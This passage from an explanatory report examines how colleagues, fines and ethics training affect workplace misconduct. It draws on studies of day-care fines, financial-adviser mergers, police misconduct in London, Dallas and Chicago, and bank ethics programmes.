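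The later experiment measured part of this inference. Participants who read about dishonest peers rated the company's punishment 2.09 points weaker than those who read about honest ones. Changing the stated penalty from a warning to dismissal changed the rating by only 0.62 points. Participants therefore learned more about punishment from colleagues' behaviour than from the company's policy. According to Koetz and Hudson, dishonest peers raised expected gift-taking by 0.31 points by changing how participants saw the punishment and the code. That is about a tenth of the peers' total effect, so most of their influence must have come some other way, such as through the wish to fit in.

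The written answers give little support to the idea that harsh punishment backfires. With dishonest peers and a vague code, participants gave peers' behaviour as a reason for keeping the phone themselves 14 times under weak punishment (41 people) and four times under strong punishment (32 people). They gave this reason for Alex at about the same rate under both punishments. These are counts of statements rather than decisions, but one would expect them to rise under strong punishment if harsh threats made people imitate their colleagues more.

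Across the four versions with dishonest peers, participants named peers' behaviour 121 times as a reason for Alex to keep the phone, but only 38 times as a reason to keep it themselves. They gave moral reasons for refusing it 67 times for themselves and 20 times for Alex. Koetz and Hudson asked about Alex because people often give respectable answers about themselves and underestimate how much others influence them. It is equally possible that participants were too cynical about Alex. This matters for the main experiment because its 374 managers predicted only what Alex would do. Their answers show what managers believe about a stranger in a company where accepting gifts is common, but not how many of them would keep the phone.

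### Small fines and business decisions

Tenbrunsel and Messick had participants decide whether to break an agreement to reduce emissions. If a fine leads someone to see this as a business decision, they will ask whether cheating is profitable. It often is when the fine is small and detection is unlikely. For example, if cheating saves $100,000 and carries a 5 per cent chance of a $200,000 fine, the expected fine is $10,000 and the expected gain is $90,000.

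A stronger fine affects only the people who make this calculation. Kopelman, Weber and Messick (2002), in *Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas*, report that strong sanctions reduced cheating among participants who saw the decision as a business one. The sanctions made no difference to those who saw it as an ethical one, few of whom cheated anyway.

An invented example shows how the two effects combine:

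| Fine | See a business decision | Cheating among them | Cheating among the rest | Cheating overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 80% | 10% | 31% |
| Weak | 60% | 75% | 10% | 49% |
| Strong | 60% | 20% | 10% | 16% |

The weak fine deters a few of the people who see the choice as a business decision, but it also doubles the number who see it that way, and cheating rises from 31 to 49 per cent. With these figures, a fine reduces cheating overall only if fewer than 45 per cent of the people who see a business decision still cheat. A company that introduces a small penalty and plans to increase it later could therefore make conduct worse in the meantime.

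Other experiments support the idea that framing can change conduct. In one that Kopelman and colleagues review, participants read news items about either entrepreneurial or cooperative business strategies, then played a game in which they could contribute to a shared good. Those who had read about entrepreneurial strategies cooperated in about 39 per cent of rounds, compared with 75 per cent for those who had read about cooperative ones. The game had no fine, so the framing could not have worked through a change in incentives.

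The same reasoning suggests how fines might interact with self-focused colleagues. Suppose that 90 per cent of a department see such choices as business decisions, and the other figures in the example stay the same. Without a fine, 73 per cent cheat. A weak fine reduces cheating slightly, to about 69 per cent, because few people still see the choice as ethical and could be led to see it as a business decision instead. A strong fine reduces cheating to 19 per cent, a far larger drop than from 31 to 16 per cent in the more ethical department. Both fines would give a negative d, and the weak one would increase cheating only where most people had been behaving well. Tenbrunsel and Messick varied sanctions rather than colleagues' conduct, so their experiments don't test this prediction. Koetz and Hudson varied colleagues' conduct, but even their mildest policy included a warning, so they could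 not compare a weak penalty with none.

### Fines for late parents

Real fines can have the same effect. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied parents who collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, or about $2.70, for each child collected at least ten minutes late. They removed it twelve weeks later. The table gives the average number of late collections per centre each week.

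| Centres | Before the fine | During the fine | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Parents collected their children late more often at all six centres that introduced the fine. This is an example of crowding out, in which a payment or penalty displaces people's own reasons for behaving well. Parents who had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting could now regard the extra time as a service they had paid for, even though the money went to the centre's owner, not the teacher.

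Gneezy and Rustichini prefer the explanation that the fine gave parents information about the consequences of being late. The original contract gave a closing time but no penalty for missing it, so parents could imagine that repeated lateness would lead to something serious, such as losing their child's place. Parents inferred from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen, and they still believed this after the centres dropped the fine. An employer that publishes low penalties may reassure its staff in the same way, for example if employees who had feared dismissal for accepting gifts read that the penalty is a verbal warning.

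In *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), the same researchers, Gneezy and Rustichini, found a similar rise in lateness at another ten centres. This time they had data on individual families, and lateness increased most in families that had often been late before the fine. The result fits better with the idea that parents who already found lateness convenient learned how little it would cost than with the idea that the fine mainly made punctual parents feel less guilty about being late. In that case, one might expect the largest increase among punctual parents.

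Crowding out is far from universal, and Gneezy and Rustichini expected a very large fine to stop parents from coming late. When other researchers gave people online a written version of the day-care situation, a fine reduced lateness. People who only imagine a fine may assume that it deters, so the results on punishment in Alex's company also call for caution. The pollution decision was hypothetical too, but there a weak sanction increased cheating.

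### Who responds to a penalty

Fines can have opposite effects on different people. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) report an experiment in which participants accepted payment for a task and could then leave it undone, which gave a partner extra work. Some faced no fine for this, some a low fine and some a fine in proportion to the extra work. Average performance was the same in all three groups. But fines made participants who generally cared more about other people's outcomes less likely to do the task, and more selfish participants more likely to do it.

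This finding supports part of the prediction about departments. If selfish people respond to penalties and generous people resent them or treat them as a fee for breaking the rules, penalties will do the most good where selfish people are common. But the finding concerns each person's own character, not the influence of colleagues. A generous employee might react differently to a fine among selfish colleagues than among generous ones.

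Who receives a fine can also affect compliance. Generous participants complied more when they paid the fine to the experimenter instead of their partner. Kornhauser and colleagues think that people see a payment to the partner as compensation for the extra work, but can see a payment to anyone else only as punishment. If they are right, companies should avoid penalties that look like a price for breaking the rules. *Fee vs Fine*, a study in which people could take money and might have to pay for doing so, also found that a penalty made some people behave worse and others better. But calling the payment a fee, which sounds more like a price, improved behaviour more than calling it a fine.

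In *Deviant or Wrong*, Bicchieri, Dimant and Xiao (2018) tested whether information about other people makes a weak penalty more effective. Their 418 participants played a game in which an investor could send 4 or 8 tokens to a partner. The experimenters tripled the amount, and the investor could ask the partner to return at least half of the tripled amount. In some versions, a partner who then returned less lost 5 tokens. Even with this penalty, a partner who kept everything ended up with more than one who returned half, by 1 token after a transfer of 4 and by 7 tokens after a transfer of 8.

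Neither the penalty nor the information increased returns by itself. Combining the penalty with the information that most people in an earlier session thought partners should return at least half increased returns, but only when compliance cost little. When compliance cost a lot, combining the penalty with the information that most people had returned half could reduce returns. Bicchieri and colleagues suggest that people can dismiss what others do as mere custom, and that a penalty for breaking a custom seems less legitimate than one for doing wrong.

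In the company where eight of ten buyers accept wine but six of ten think it wrong, a manager could apply this finding by announcing that six of ten disapprove, along with a modest penalty. Someone would first have to find out what the buyers really think. A buyer gives up little by returning a bottle of wine, so there is more reason to expect the announcement to work for wine than for a large commission.

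Penalties may also change what people believe about their colleagues. *Fighting Noncooperative Behavior in Organizations*, a review of such research, argues that sanctions undermine trust in other people's motives. An employee who sees colleagues follow a rule can't tell whether they care about it or fear punishment. In two laboratory experiments by Chen, Pillutla and Yao (2009), reported in *Unintended Consequences of Cooperation Inducing and Maintaining Mechanisms in Public Goods Dilemmas*, rewards and punishments appeared to weaken group members' own inclination to cooperate.

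Such a loss may show only when nobody is enforcing the rules. Weber, Kopelman and Messick describe a 1988 experiment by Toshio Yamagishi in which American participants cooperated more than Japanese participants when there were no sanctions. Yamagishi argued that people in Japan were used to close mutual monitoring and had learned to trust the system rather than the individuals around them. Many other differences between the two countries could explain the result. But if Yamagishi was right, strict controls could keep conduct good for years and still leave employees with little reason to trust one another once the controls were gone.

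## Financial advisers and police officers who were given new colleagues

The experiments on the supplier's phone and on emissions used invented companies. To measure peer effects on real misconduct, researchers need official records of what people did after a merger or staff transfer gave them colleagues they hadn't chosen. Regulators and police forces keep such records.

### What happens when two branches merge

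A merger can bring together in one office people who did not choose to work with each other. In *Is Fraud Contagious?*, Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018) used mergers between US advisory firms to test whether financial advisers behave worse after meeting colleagues with a record of misconduct. Advisers register with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), whose records include each adviser's past employers and customer complaints.

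An invented merger in the 2015 working paper by Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, *Is Fraud Contagious?*, illustrates the method. The acquiring firm has branches in Atlanta, Boston and Chicago, and the target firm has branches in Boston, Chicago and Detroit. After the merger, the two Boston branches combine, and so do the two Chicago branches. Only the acquirer's Boston advisers have a history of fraud. The test then has three steps:

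1. Take the advisers who worked for the target firm. Those in Boston now share an office with people who have committed fraud, while those in Chicago have new colleagues with clean records.
2. Count how many advisers in each group commit fraud over the next three years.
3. Compare the two rates. Both groups come from the same firm and went through the same merger, so neither the firm nor the merger can explain a difference.

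The statistical model gives each firm in each merger its own baseline, so it uses only differences between branches of the same firm. If a firm with a poor reputation looked for a respectable buyer, that would affect its Boston and Chicago advisers alike and would not explain those differences. The new colleagues' record covers the three years before the merger, when the advisers had not yet met them and could not have influenced their conduct.

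Comparing whole firms would be misleading, because similar firms tend to merge. Tookes and Yimfor (2021) found in *Misconduct Synergies* that acquirers tend to buy targets with levels of misconduct similar to their own. The comparison between branches still assumes that firms do not choose merger partners because of features of particular branches that are linked to fraud.

The working paper covers 483 mergers between 1999 and 2011 and about 151,000 advisers. Typical complaints were that an adviser had recommended unsuitable investments, traded without permission, traded excessively to earn commission or misled a customer. The published article uses the broader word "misconduct" and reports more than 26,000 substantiated cases. *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team* (Dimmock and Gerken, 2018), a summary for managers, defines a case as a complaint that the adviser either settled for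 at least $10,000 or lost in arbitration.

### The size of the effect

Advisers were 37 per cent more likely to commit misconduct if their new colleagues had a history of it, according to the published article. In the working paper, the figure is 38 per cent for advisers whose new colleagues had an above-average fraud rate, meaning that more than 1.14 per cent of those colleagues had committed fraud in the previous three years.

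In the working paper, 1.80 per cent of all advisers committed fraud in the three years after a merger. A 37 per cent increase would add about 0.67 percentage points, making roughly 25 offenders per 1,000 advisers instead of 18. This slightly overstates the effect, because the 1.80 per cent already includes advisers who met colleagues with a bad record. A linear model in the paper estimates the increase directly at 0.6 percentage points. More than 97 per cent of the advisers who met such colleagues would still have no substantiated complaint three years later.

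An adviser's own past conduct predicts fraud far more strongly than colleagues' conduct does. In the working paper, 15.19 per cent of advisers who had committed fraud in the three years before the merger did so again in the three years after it, compared with 1.65 per cent of other advisers. Colleagues' recent conduct also mattered more than their older conduct. When Dimmock et al. counted colleagues' fraud over the previous ten years instead of three, the estimated peer effect fell by about half.

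Dimmock and Gerken also estimate that each case of misconduct leads to another 0.59 cases through peer effects. Their summary does not show the calculation, but 0.59 is the total if each case directly causes 0.37 more, each of those causes another 0.37, and so on (0.37 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 0.59). If they calculated it this way, the estimate is probably too high, because the 37 per cent is an increase in each colleague's small risk. That increase is 0.67 percentage points per person, so it would take about 55 exposed colleagues to produce 0.37 extra cases. The combined branches in the working paper had about 26 advisers on average.

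### Checks on the merger result

Dimmock and colleagues describe several checks in the working paper. The first was a placebo test, in which a computer randomly assigned advisers to branches of their merged firm 5,000 times and repeated the analysis each time with these imaginary colleagues. The actual coefficient was 0.330, which corresponds to the 38 per cent increase on a logarithmic scale where 0 means no effect. With imaginary colleagues, the coefficient averaged −0.006 and never exceeded 0.155.

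Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation. But the random assignment also separated advisers from their real cities and supervisors, so it cannot rule out the influence of either. To account for location, the team compared branches of the same firm in the same county and found a coefficient of 0.399.

Lax supervision was harder to rule out, because it could have led to more fraud at a branch before the merger and among the newcomers afterwards. The team added a variable for whether a supervisor at the new branch had committed fraud, which hardly changed the effect of colleagues (0.318). They then left all supervisors out of the analysis and got nearly the same result (0.317). However, a supervisor with a clean record can still fail to check anyone's work.

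Another, indirect test compares advisers from the two merging firms. The acquirer's procedures usually survive a merger, so if poor procedures caused the fraud, they should mainly affect advisers arriving from the target firm. The effect was about the same for both groups, although the estimate of the difference was imprecise. Dimmock and colleagues also found similar effects for both groups in the published article.

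Colleagues seemed to have more influence when they resembled the adviser. In the working paper, the effect was larger if one of the new colleagues with a fraud record was within five years of the adviser's age or of the same ethnicity (inferred from surnames). Dimmock and Gerken, in *Research*, a version of their summary, describe the effect as nearly twice as large when adviser and colleague shared an ethnicity. People probably talk more with colleagues like themselves, so the pattern fits personal influence better than poor procedures. But the evidence is weak, because both differences were significant only at the 10 per cent level. A branch with many offenders is also more likely to include one who resembles a given adviser, so some of the apparent effect of similarity may come from the number of offenders.

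The records cannot show what advisers learned from each other. Dimmock and colleagues suggest that advisers may find out how profitable misconduct is and how to avoid detection, or may adopt a branch's norms, such as a lack of respect for clients. They may also imitate colleagues to keep up with them. The records also leave out misconduct that customers did not notice. If customers hear about earlier cases at a branch, they may become more willing to complain about everyone there, and part of the 37 per cent would then reflect better detection.

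In the equation for misconduct, worse peers change misconduct by c + dF, where c is the direct effect of peers, F is the existing strength of the firm's formal systems, and d is the interaction between peers and those systems. The merger studies estimate this sum, but because they compare branches of one firm, they cannot separate c from d or show whether formal systems work better or worse among bad peers. Comparing the 37 per cent effect between firms with strict and lax compliance systems would test this directly.

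### Mergers after which misconduct fell

Tookes and Yimfor studied 419 mergers of US advisory firms between 2004 and mid-2020 and found that new disciplinary events in the combined firm fell by 25 to 34 per cent. The estimate depends on whether the count includes all 23 categories that FINRA discloses, including bankruptcies, which need not involve wrongdoing, or only the six that most clearly indicate misconduct.

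The researchers compared each merged firm with an artificial one, made by pairing unmerged firms with similar numbers of employees, disciplinary records and locations. Misconduct fell in the real merged firms relative to the artificial ones, so a general decline in the industry does not explain the result.

Misconduct fell after mergers mainly because employees with records of misconduct left. Before a merger, employees of the target firm with such records were not noticeably more likely to leave than their colleagues, but afterwards they were. The link between misconduct and departure also strengthened at the acquiring firm, though much less. Tookes and Yimfor then calculated what misconduct would have been if everyone who left for another advisory firm had stayed, counting the leavers' later misconduct as the merged firm's. On this calculation, misconduct would have stayed flat or risen.

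The calculation may somewhat overstate the benefit of the departures, because some of the misconduct that Tookes and Yimfor added back might never have happened at the merged firm. People dismissed for misconduct often join firms where others have similar records, and their new colleagues may make their conduct worse.

Tookes and Yimfor see their result as compatible with contagion. A hypothetical merged firm of 1,000 advisers illustrates why. In this firm, 950 advisers have clean records and a 1.5 per cent risk of misconduct over three years, while 50 have a record of misconduct and a 15 per cent risk. The merger gives 100 of the clean advisers new colleagues with a record, which raises the risk for those 100 by 37 per cent.

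| Situation | Cases among clean advisers | Cases among those with a record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the merger | 14.3 | 7.5 | 21.8 |
| After it, if nobody leaves | 14.8 | 7.5 | 22.3 |
| After it, if 40 of the 50 with a record leave | 14.8 | 1.5 | 16.3 |

Bad colleagues make some advisers worse, which adds about half a case of misconduct, but the departures remove six, so misconduct falls by 25 per cent. Dimmock et al. compare advisers who met different colleagues, while Tookes and Yimfor compare the whole firm's conduct before and after the merger.

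The equation treats the behaviour of peers, P, as fixed, but a firm that dismisses offenders changes P. Discipline can reduce misconduct even if it deters nobody, because it removes the people most likely to offend and the bad example they set. This is a reason to value formal systems in a workplace with bad peers, whatever the sign of d. Customers as a whole may gain much less, because advisers who leave one firm can carry on working at another. Tookes and Yimfor cite earlier research in which about half of the advisers with a record of misconduct kept their jobs afterwards.

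### Honest advisers who leave

Honest employees can leave too. In *Misconduct and Market Implications of Honest Advisers' Decisions*, Gelman and Shoham (2026) followed US advisers from 2004 to 2019 and classed them as honest if they had no disciplinary record so far. In years after misconduct at their firm, 17.8 per cent of honest advisers left, compared with 15.3 per cent in other years. Advisers with a record hardly responded to misconduct by others.

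In the main estimate, when a firm's misconduct rate rose by one standard deviation, honest advisers' chance of leaving increased by about 2.5 percentage points more than that of the others, a difference equal to 14.6 per cent of the average turnover rate. One standard deviation is 5.15 percentage points, while the average firm's annual misconduct rate is only 0.8 per cent, so the estimate describes a year with far more misconduct than usual.

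The honest advisers moved to firms with less misconduct. Gelman and Shoham argue that they left to protect their reputations with clients. Departures rose more when the misconduct was nearby, when it involved senior staff and when the media had covered it. Advisers who left only because they disliked working with dishonest people would have less reason to care about media coverage. Departures also rose more at firms that had joined the Broker Protocol, an agreement that lets departing advisers take clients with them without fear of a lawsuit.

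Such departures are a form of selection. If a firm has ten offenders among 100 advisers and 20 honest ones leave, the share of offenders rises from 10 to 12.5 per cent although nobody's conduct has changed. The merger studies avoid this problem by following individual advisers. Dimmock and colleagues also checked whether early departures had distorted their result. They treated advisers who left the target firm as if they had moved to the branch that most of their old colleagues joined, and the coefficient fell only from 0.330 to 0.289.

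Sorting and contagion can also reinforce each other. A firm that keeps its offenders may lose the people best able to set a good example, which leaves those who remain with a larger share of dishonest colleagues. But honest advisers can leave only if other firms will hire them and their clients will follow.

### Police transfers in London

Police officers change teams often, and not always by choice. PBS's *Study finds misconduct spreads among police officers like contagion* describes how the behavioural economists Edika Quispe-Torreblanca and Neil Stewart used records from 2011 to 2014 on 35,000 members of London's Metropolitan Police. They studied how an officer's conduct changed when moves between groups altered how many of the officer's peers had a history of misconduct. Like many researchers on policing, they measured misconduct by allegations.

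If the share of peers with such a history rose by 10 per cent (for example, one more member in a group of ten), an officer's chance of misconduct over the next three months rose by nearly 8 per cent. PBS does not make clear whether that means 8 per cent of the original chance or 8 percentage points. A 2 per cent chance of misconduct would rise to about 2.2 per cent on the first reading and to 10 per cent on the second. The size of the effect surprised Quispe-Torreblanca and Stewart, which suggests the second reading. One offender would then lead to about 0.7 more among nine colleagues within three months, a far stronger effect than among financial advisers.

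Some of the apparent peer influence in London may come from managers. Quispe-Torreblanca and Stewart treated officers with the same line manager as peers, so an officer who changed groups usually changed manager as well. *Personnel Economics in Policing* (2025), a dissertation on American police, found that sergeants differ substantially in how they affect their officers' arrests, and the same may be true of misconduct. Allegations could also rise because supervisors watch a team more closely after a known offender joins.

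### No contagion in Dallas

Researchers studying the Dallas police found no sign that misconduct spread between officers. They used records of more than 1.1 million emergency incidents in 2013 and 2014 to work out which of 3,475 officers had answered calls together each day. They tested whether officers were more likely to commit misconduct after sharing calls with colleagues who had committed it, giving more weight to recent calls.

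An additional call shared with a misbehaving colleague was associated with a 19 per cent lower risk of misconduct, but the estimate was very uncertain (p = 0.197). The data are compatible with effects ranging from a reduction of about 41 per cent to an increase of about 11 per cent. An officer's own disciplinary history predicted misconduct much more clearly.

The Dallas and London results may differ because the researchers measured exposure differently. The Dallas study counted a colleague as misbehaving only on the day of the misconduct. An officer who spent months answering calls with a colleague who repeatedly misbehaved would have almost no recorded exposure unless they shared a call on a day when the misconduct occurred. The London study counted peers' histories of misconduct. The results may also differ because officers who share a manager may talk every day for months, while officers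 who meet at an emergency may exchange only a few words.

The misconduct also differed, in that most cases in Dallas were administrative, such as breaking the rules on sick leave or being absent without permission, and colleagues at an emergency would see little of that to imitate. The records covered only cases that ended in discipline. The researchers also left out 131 incidents involving more than one of the officers, although one would most expect to find peer influence in misconduct committed together. *Identifying misconduct-committing officer crews in the Chicago police department* cites research in which more than half of civilian complaints named more than one officer. The Dallas result is good evidence that brief contact on calls does not strongly spread minor rule-breaking, but it is much weaker evidence about long-standing teams or serious abuse.

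*Network Exposure and Excessive Use of Force* connects Chicago police officers who were named in the same complaints. Officers whose co-accused colleagues had worse histories were more likely to face complaints of excessive force. Officers may choose whom they get into trouble with, so selection could explain much of this association.

*Network Effects in Police Use of Force* (Ba, Holz and Rivera, 2019) uses a random lottery that determined which Chicago officers attended the police academy together. When an officer was injured on duty, former classmates used substantially more force in the following week, and more civilians were injured. Officers' own injuries did not fall significantly. Because the lottery grouped classmates at random, this is strong evidence that peers affect each other's conduct, but the classmates were reacting to an injury and may not have been copying anyone's misconduct.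 Fear or anger would explain such a rapid response better than a gradual change in norms.

### Whether good conduct spreads too

Dimmock and Gerken conclude that employees seem to learn bad behaviour from colleagues more easily than good. Tookes and Yimfor also note that the merger study found no spread of good behaviour. In London, however, PBS reports that when the number of misbehaving officers in a group fell, the remaining members became less likely to commit misconduct.

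The working paper's figures offer some support for Dimmock and Gerken. The table gives the share of advisers with no fraud in the three years before a merger who committed fraud in the three years after it.

| Old colleagues' fraud rate | New colleagues' rate below average | New colleagues' rate above average |
|---|---|---|
| Below average | 1.51% | 2.42% |
| Above average | 1.99% | 2.41% |

Advisers from a good branch had a misconduct rate 0.91 percentage points higher when their new colleagues were bad than when they were good. For advisers from a bad branch, the rate was only 0.42 percentage points lower with good new colleagues than with bad ones. These differences come from raw percentages, without the comparison within firms that makes the main result convincing.

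Good influence is also much harder to see in the data than bad influence, because almost all advisers have clean records, which honest colleagues can't improve. Advisers with a recent record made up only 1.14 per cent of the working paper's sample, or about 1,700 people, of whom about 260 offended again. Even if honest colleagues tended to reform these advisers, the effect could be hard to detect in such a small group, so failing to find it is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

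The main comparison could not show whether bad colleagues made advisers more likely to offend, good colleagues made them less likely to, or both. If advisers who join a bad branch are 37 per cent more likely to offend than those who join a good one, then the second group is 27 per cent less likely to offend than the first. Separating the two effects would require a third group of otherwise similar advisers whose colleagues did not change.

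When an employer deals with an offender by transferring them, as police forces often do, the overall effect depends on whether people learn bad habits from colleagues more easily than they lose them. If they learn and lose them equally easily, and the two teams are the same size, the old team improves as much as the new one deteriorates, so the transfer makes no difference overall. If bad habits are easier to learn than to lose, the old team keeps some of them while the new team acquires its own, and each transfer leaves the organisation worse off.

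## Ethics training in banks and programmes that exist only on paper

Companies can change who works with whom by dismissing or transferring people, but most also try to improve the conduct of their existing staff, usually through ethics training. American companies have a financial reason to offer it, since federal sentencing guidelines let courts reduce a convicted company's fine if it had an effective ethics programme. Critics call many of these programmes cosmetic, because a company may hope for a lower fine even if its training doesn't change anyone's conduct. *Study finds ethics can be taught* (Sutherland, 2020) quotes the management writer Peter Drucker, who thought that business ethics courses existed "largely for the sake of appearances".

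### One training session at a bank

Warren, Gaspar and Laufer (2014), in *Is Formal Ethics Training Merely Cosmetic?*, surveyed bank employees before a single session of formal ethics training and over the two years after it. Two years later, employees still reported less unethical behaviour around them and stronger intentions to behave ethically than before the training. They also still had a better opinion of the bank's norms and of how it managed ethics. The bank's stated values became more important to them after the training, but this gain did not last beyond the second year.

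Earlier theorists argued that training produces lasting improvements in behaviour by making employees adopt their company's values. Warren and colleagues think their results conflict with this, because the other improvements lasted after the values faded. Values might still have started the change. If the session led some employees to behave better, their colleagues would have seen a new norm and could have kept following it after everyone had forgotten the bank's list of values.

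The study had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the training from that of other changes over the same period, such as new managers, stricter regulators or the departure of a few offenders. Suppose the share of employees who saw misconduct fell from 30 to 20 per cent at a bank that introduced training, and from 30 to 22 per cent at similar banks that did not. The training would then account for only two percentage points of the ten-point fall.

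Training also teaches people which answers their employer would like to hear, which could inflate their stated intentions. Reports of other people's misconduct are less prone to this problem. If anything, employees who have learned to recognise misconduct should report more of it, so a lasting fall in such reports is encouraging. If employees had simply become kinder in their answers, their ratings of the bank's values would probably have stayed up as well. The results therefore reflect more than goodwill after the course, but they do not show how much of the improvement the session caused.

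### Weekly discussions with a control group

The economist Job Harms and colleagues used a control group when they tested an ethics programme at about a hundred branches of a commercial bank. Half the branches discussed ethical dilemmas at their weekly meetings. In one dilemma, a customer wants insurance because his dog may damage a new sofa, and the employee must decide whether to sell him the policy or tell him that it does not cover such damage.

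The researchers sent mystery shoppers to all the branches before and during the programme to pose as customers and record the advice they received. According to Erasmus University Rotterdam, where Harms did the research, staff often gave advice that was not the best for the customer, and the programme had no significant effect on this.

The experiment could have detected a modest benefit only if it included enough visits. If half of all visits normally ended in poor advice, a programme that prevented a quarter of these cases would lower that share by 12.5 percentage points. With one visit to each of a hundred branches during the programme, the margin of error would be about 20 points, so the experiment could easily miss this drop. With five visits to each branch, the margin would be at best about 9 points.

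The result is still a reason for caution about Warren and colleagues' findings, because Harms sent shoppers to see what employees did, while Warren and colleagues asked employees what they intended and had noticed. Discussing the sofa may convince employees that they should be honest with customers, but they may still sell as they did before.

### An exam with less ethics in it

Much stronger evidence that ethics training can work comes from a change to the Series 66, an American exam that financial representatives can pass to qualify to sell investment advice. Until the end of 2009, rules and ethics made up 80 per cent of the exam and technical material 20 per cent. From January 2010 each made up half. NASAA, the association of securities regulators that designs the exam, lists financial ratios, rates of return and types of risk among the technical topics in its *Uniform Combined State Law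 Examination (Series 66) Exam Specifications and Outline* (2011). The rules and ethics questions cover topics such as how advisers may charge clients and their duty to put clients' interests before their own.

Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020), in *Can ethics be taught?*, used this change to estimate the effect of the ethics material. For example, two advisers with similar qualifications and experience might both work at the same firm in Boston in 2014. If one passed the exam in late 2009 and the other in early 2010, the first had to study more ethics. The researchers made such comparisons within the same employer, local market and year, using data on nearly 1.2 million representatives and advisers from 2007 to 2017.

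Advisers who had passed the older exam were a quarter less likely to commit misconduct in any given year. If 8 in 1,000 advisers with the newer exam committed misconduct each year, close to the average rate at US advisory firms, 6 in 1,000 with the older exam would do so. Candidates before 2010 would have spent about 22 to 30 hours more on rules and ethics than later candidates. This estimate assumes that they divided their time in proportion to the questions and prepared for 75 to 100 hours, as recommended by a guide cited in *Yes, ethics can be taught* (Beasley, 2019).

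Better knowledge of the rules may not fully explain the difference, because advisers who took the older exam also committed fewer thefts and forgeries, which the exam did not directly address and which anyone would recognise as wrong. Kowaleski and colleagues conclude that the exam changed what advisers considered acceptable. Studying the regulations may instead have made advisers more afraid of getting caught, which could deter forgery without changing anyone's idea of right and wrong. Sutherland himself suggests in MIT Sloan's *Can ethics be taught?* (2019), a press release about the study, that training may make advisers value their reputations more as well as making misconduct feel worse.

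Selection is harder to rule out in this study than in an experiment. Candidates who disliked mathematics may have hurried to take the older exam, and people who became advisers before or during the financial crisis may have differed from those who did so later. The researchers took account of experience and concluded that selection into the qualification could not fully explain the result. Every exam included some ethics questions, so the study compares more ethics with less, not with none. Technical questions replaced some of the ethics questions, and the extra technical study could also have affected conduct, for example by encouraging advisers to see their choices as business decisions.

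The exam had the largest effect on the least experienced advisers. It had little or no effect on people who already had a record of misconduct or had spent several years in the industry. Among those who responded, the effect lasted for years. Kowaleski and colleagues think studying ethics early, before people have settled into other habits, prepares them to behave well later.

This may help to explain why the weekly discussions failed. Many of the bank's employees had presumably been selling its products for some time, and they discussed the dilemmas with the colleagues they sold alongside. If those colleagues thought selling the sofa policy was fine, a discussion could have reinforced that view. Harms points to an experiment in which bank employees lied for money after answering questions about their work, while others who answered questions about a holiday were honest. Exam candidates,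 by contrast, study largely on their own and lose their chance of a licence if they fail.

### Training among colleagues who misbehave

Kowaleski and colleagues also found that the ethics material made less difference at firms where misconduct was common. Walsh, in an article also called *Can ethics be taught?*, writes that advisers at such firms were often completely unaffected. This is direct evidence on d, the interaction in the equation for misconduct, from records of real misconduct. However, the sign of d depends on how much weaker the effect was, as an invented example shows. Its rates are cases per 1,000 advisers per year.

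| Firm | Rate with newer exam | Reduction from older exam | Rate with older exam | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little misconduct | 6 | 25% | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Much misconduct, effect halved | 20 | 12.5% | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| Much misconduct, no effect | 20 | 0% | 20 | 0 |

If bad firms only halved the effect, d would be negative, because the older exam would still prevent more cases there than at good firms. A positive d would mean that the effect disappeared at bad firms. Walsh's description fits a positive d, so the study supports the view that misbehaving colleagues weaken training.

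The researchers attribute the weaker effect to contagion among colleagues. They could be right, but the advisers at bad firms may also have been less open to training from the start. People with a record of misconduct hardly responded to the exam, and they are probably more common at firms where misconduct is common. The exam would then do little at those firms even if colleagues did not influence one another. Comparing only advisers with clean records at good and bad firms would help separate the two explanations.

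Advisers who had passed the older exam were more likely to leave a firm during a scandal. At Wells Fargo, they were the advisers most likely to leave when the fake accounts became public in 2016. If the people most affected by training tend to leave bad firms, the training will look useless when judged by those who stay.

Walsh reports that advisers who had taken the older exam were 6.5 per cent more likely to leave firms before major scandals became public. Sutherland suggests that employees notice early signs, such as aggressive selling or managers who let offences pass. A regulator could look for unusual departures, but they would be hard to spot at a single firm. If 15 in 100 advisers leave in an ordinary year, a 6.5 per cent increase adds only about one more departure per 100 advisers.

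Ethics training can therefore do some harm to a bad firm by giving its more honest employees a reason to leave, though customers may still gain if those employees take their clients to a better firm. Nor can training be relied on to offset bad colleagues, because it seems to work worst among them. In the merger study, colleagues with a record of misconduct raised an adviser's risk by 37 per cent. A one-fourth reduction from training would almost cancel this increase (1.37 × 0.75 ≈ 1.03), but only if training worked equally well everywhere.

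### Which parts of a programme go with less misconduct

Training is usually one part of a larger ethics programme. *The Effectiveness of Ethics Programs* (Kaptein, 2015) reports a survey of 5,065 employees of US companies that covered nine components of such programmes. Employees observed less unethical behaviour in organisations with a programme than in those without one, and the more components an organisation had adopted, the less they observed. Accountability policies had the strongest relationship with good conduct, while screening applicants before hiring them had no relationship with it.

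Kaptein also worked out the best order in which to introduce the other eight components:

| Order | Component | Link with less unethical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code of ethics | Direct |
| 2 | Training and communication | Direct |
| 3 | Accountability policies | Direct |
| 4 | Monitoring and auditing | Direct |
| 5 | Investigation and correction policies | Direct |
| 6 | Ethics officer or office | Indirect |
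| 7 | Reporting line | Indirect |
| 8 | Incentive policies | Indirect |

This order makes some sense. Trainers need a code to explain, a company can hardly hold people accountable for rules it has not told them about, and a reporting line is of little use if nobody investigates the reports. But the evidence comes from comparing organisations with different programmes, which cannot show what would happen if one organisation introduced the same components in another order. Kaptein's sequence is also close to the one that American organisations already follow, so companies that have only the later components may be too rare, or too unusual, to test the alternatives well.

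The finding on screening is surprising, because past misconduct was by far the best predictor of future misconduct among financial advisers. Most industries have no public register of offenders, so an ordinary employer may learn little from screening. Employers most at risk from dishonest staff may also screen most carefully, which would hide any benefit of screening.

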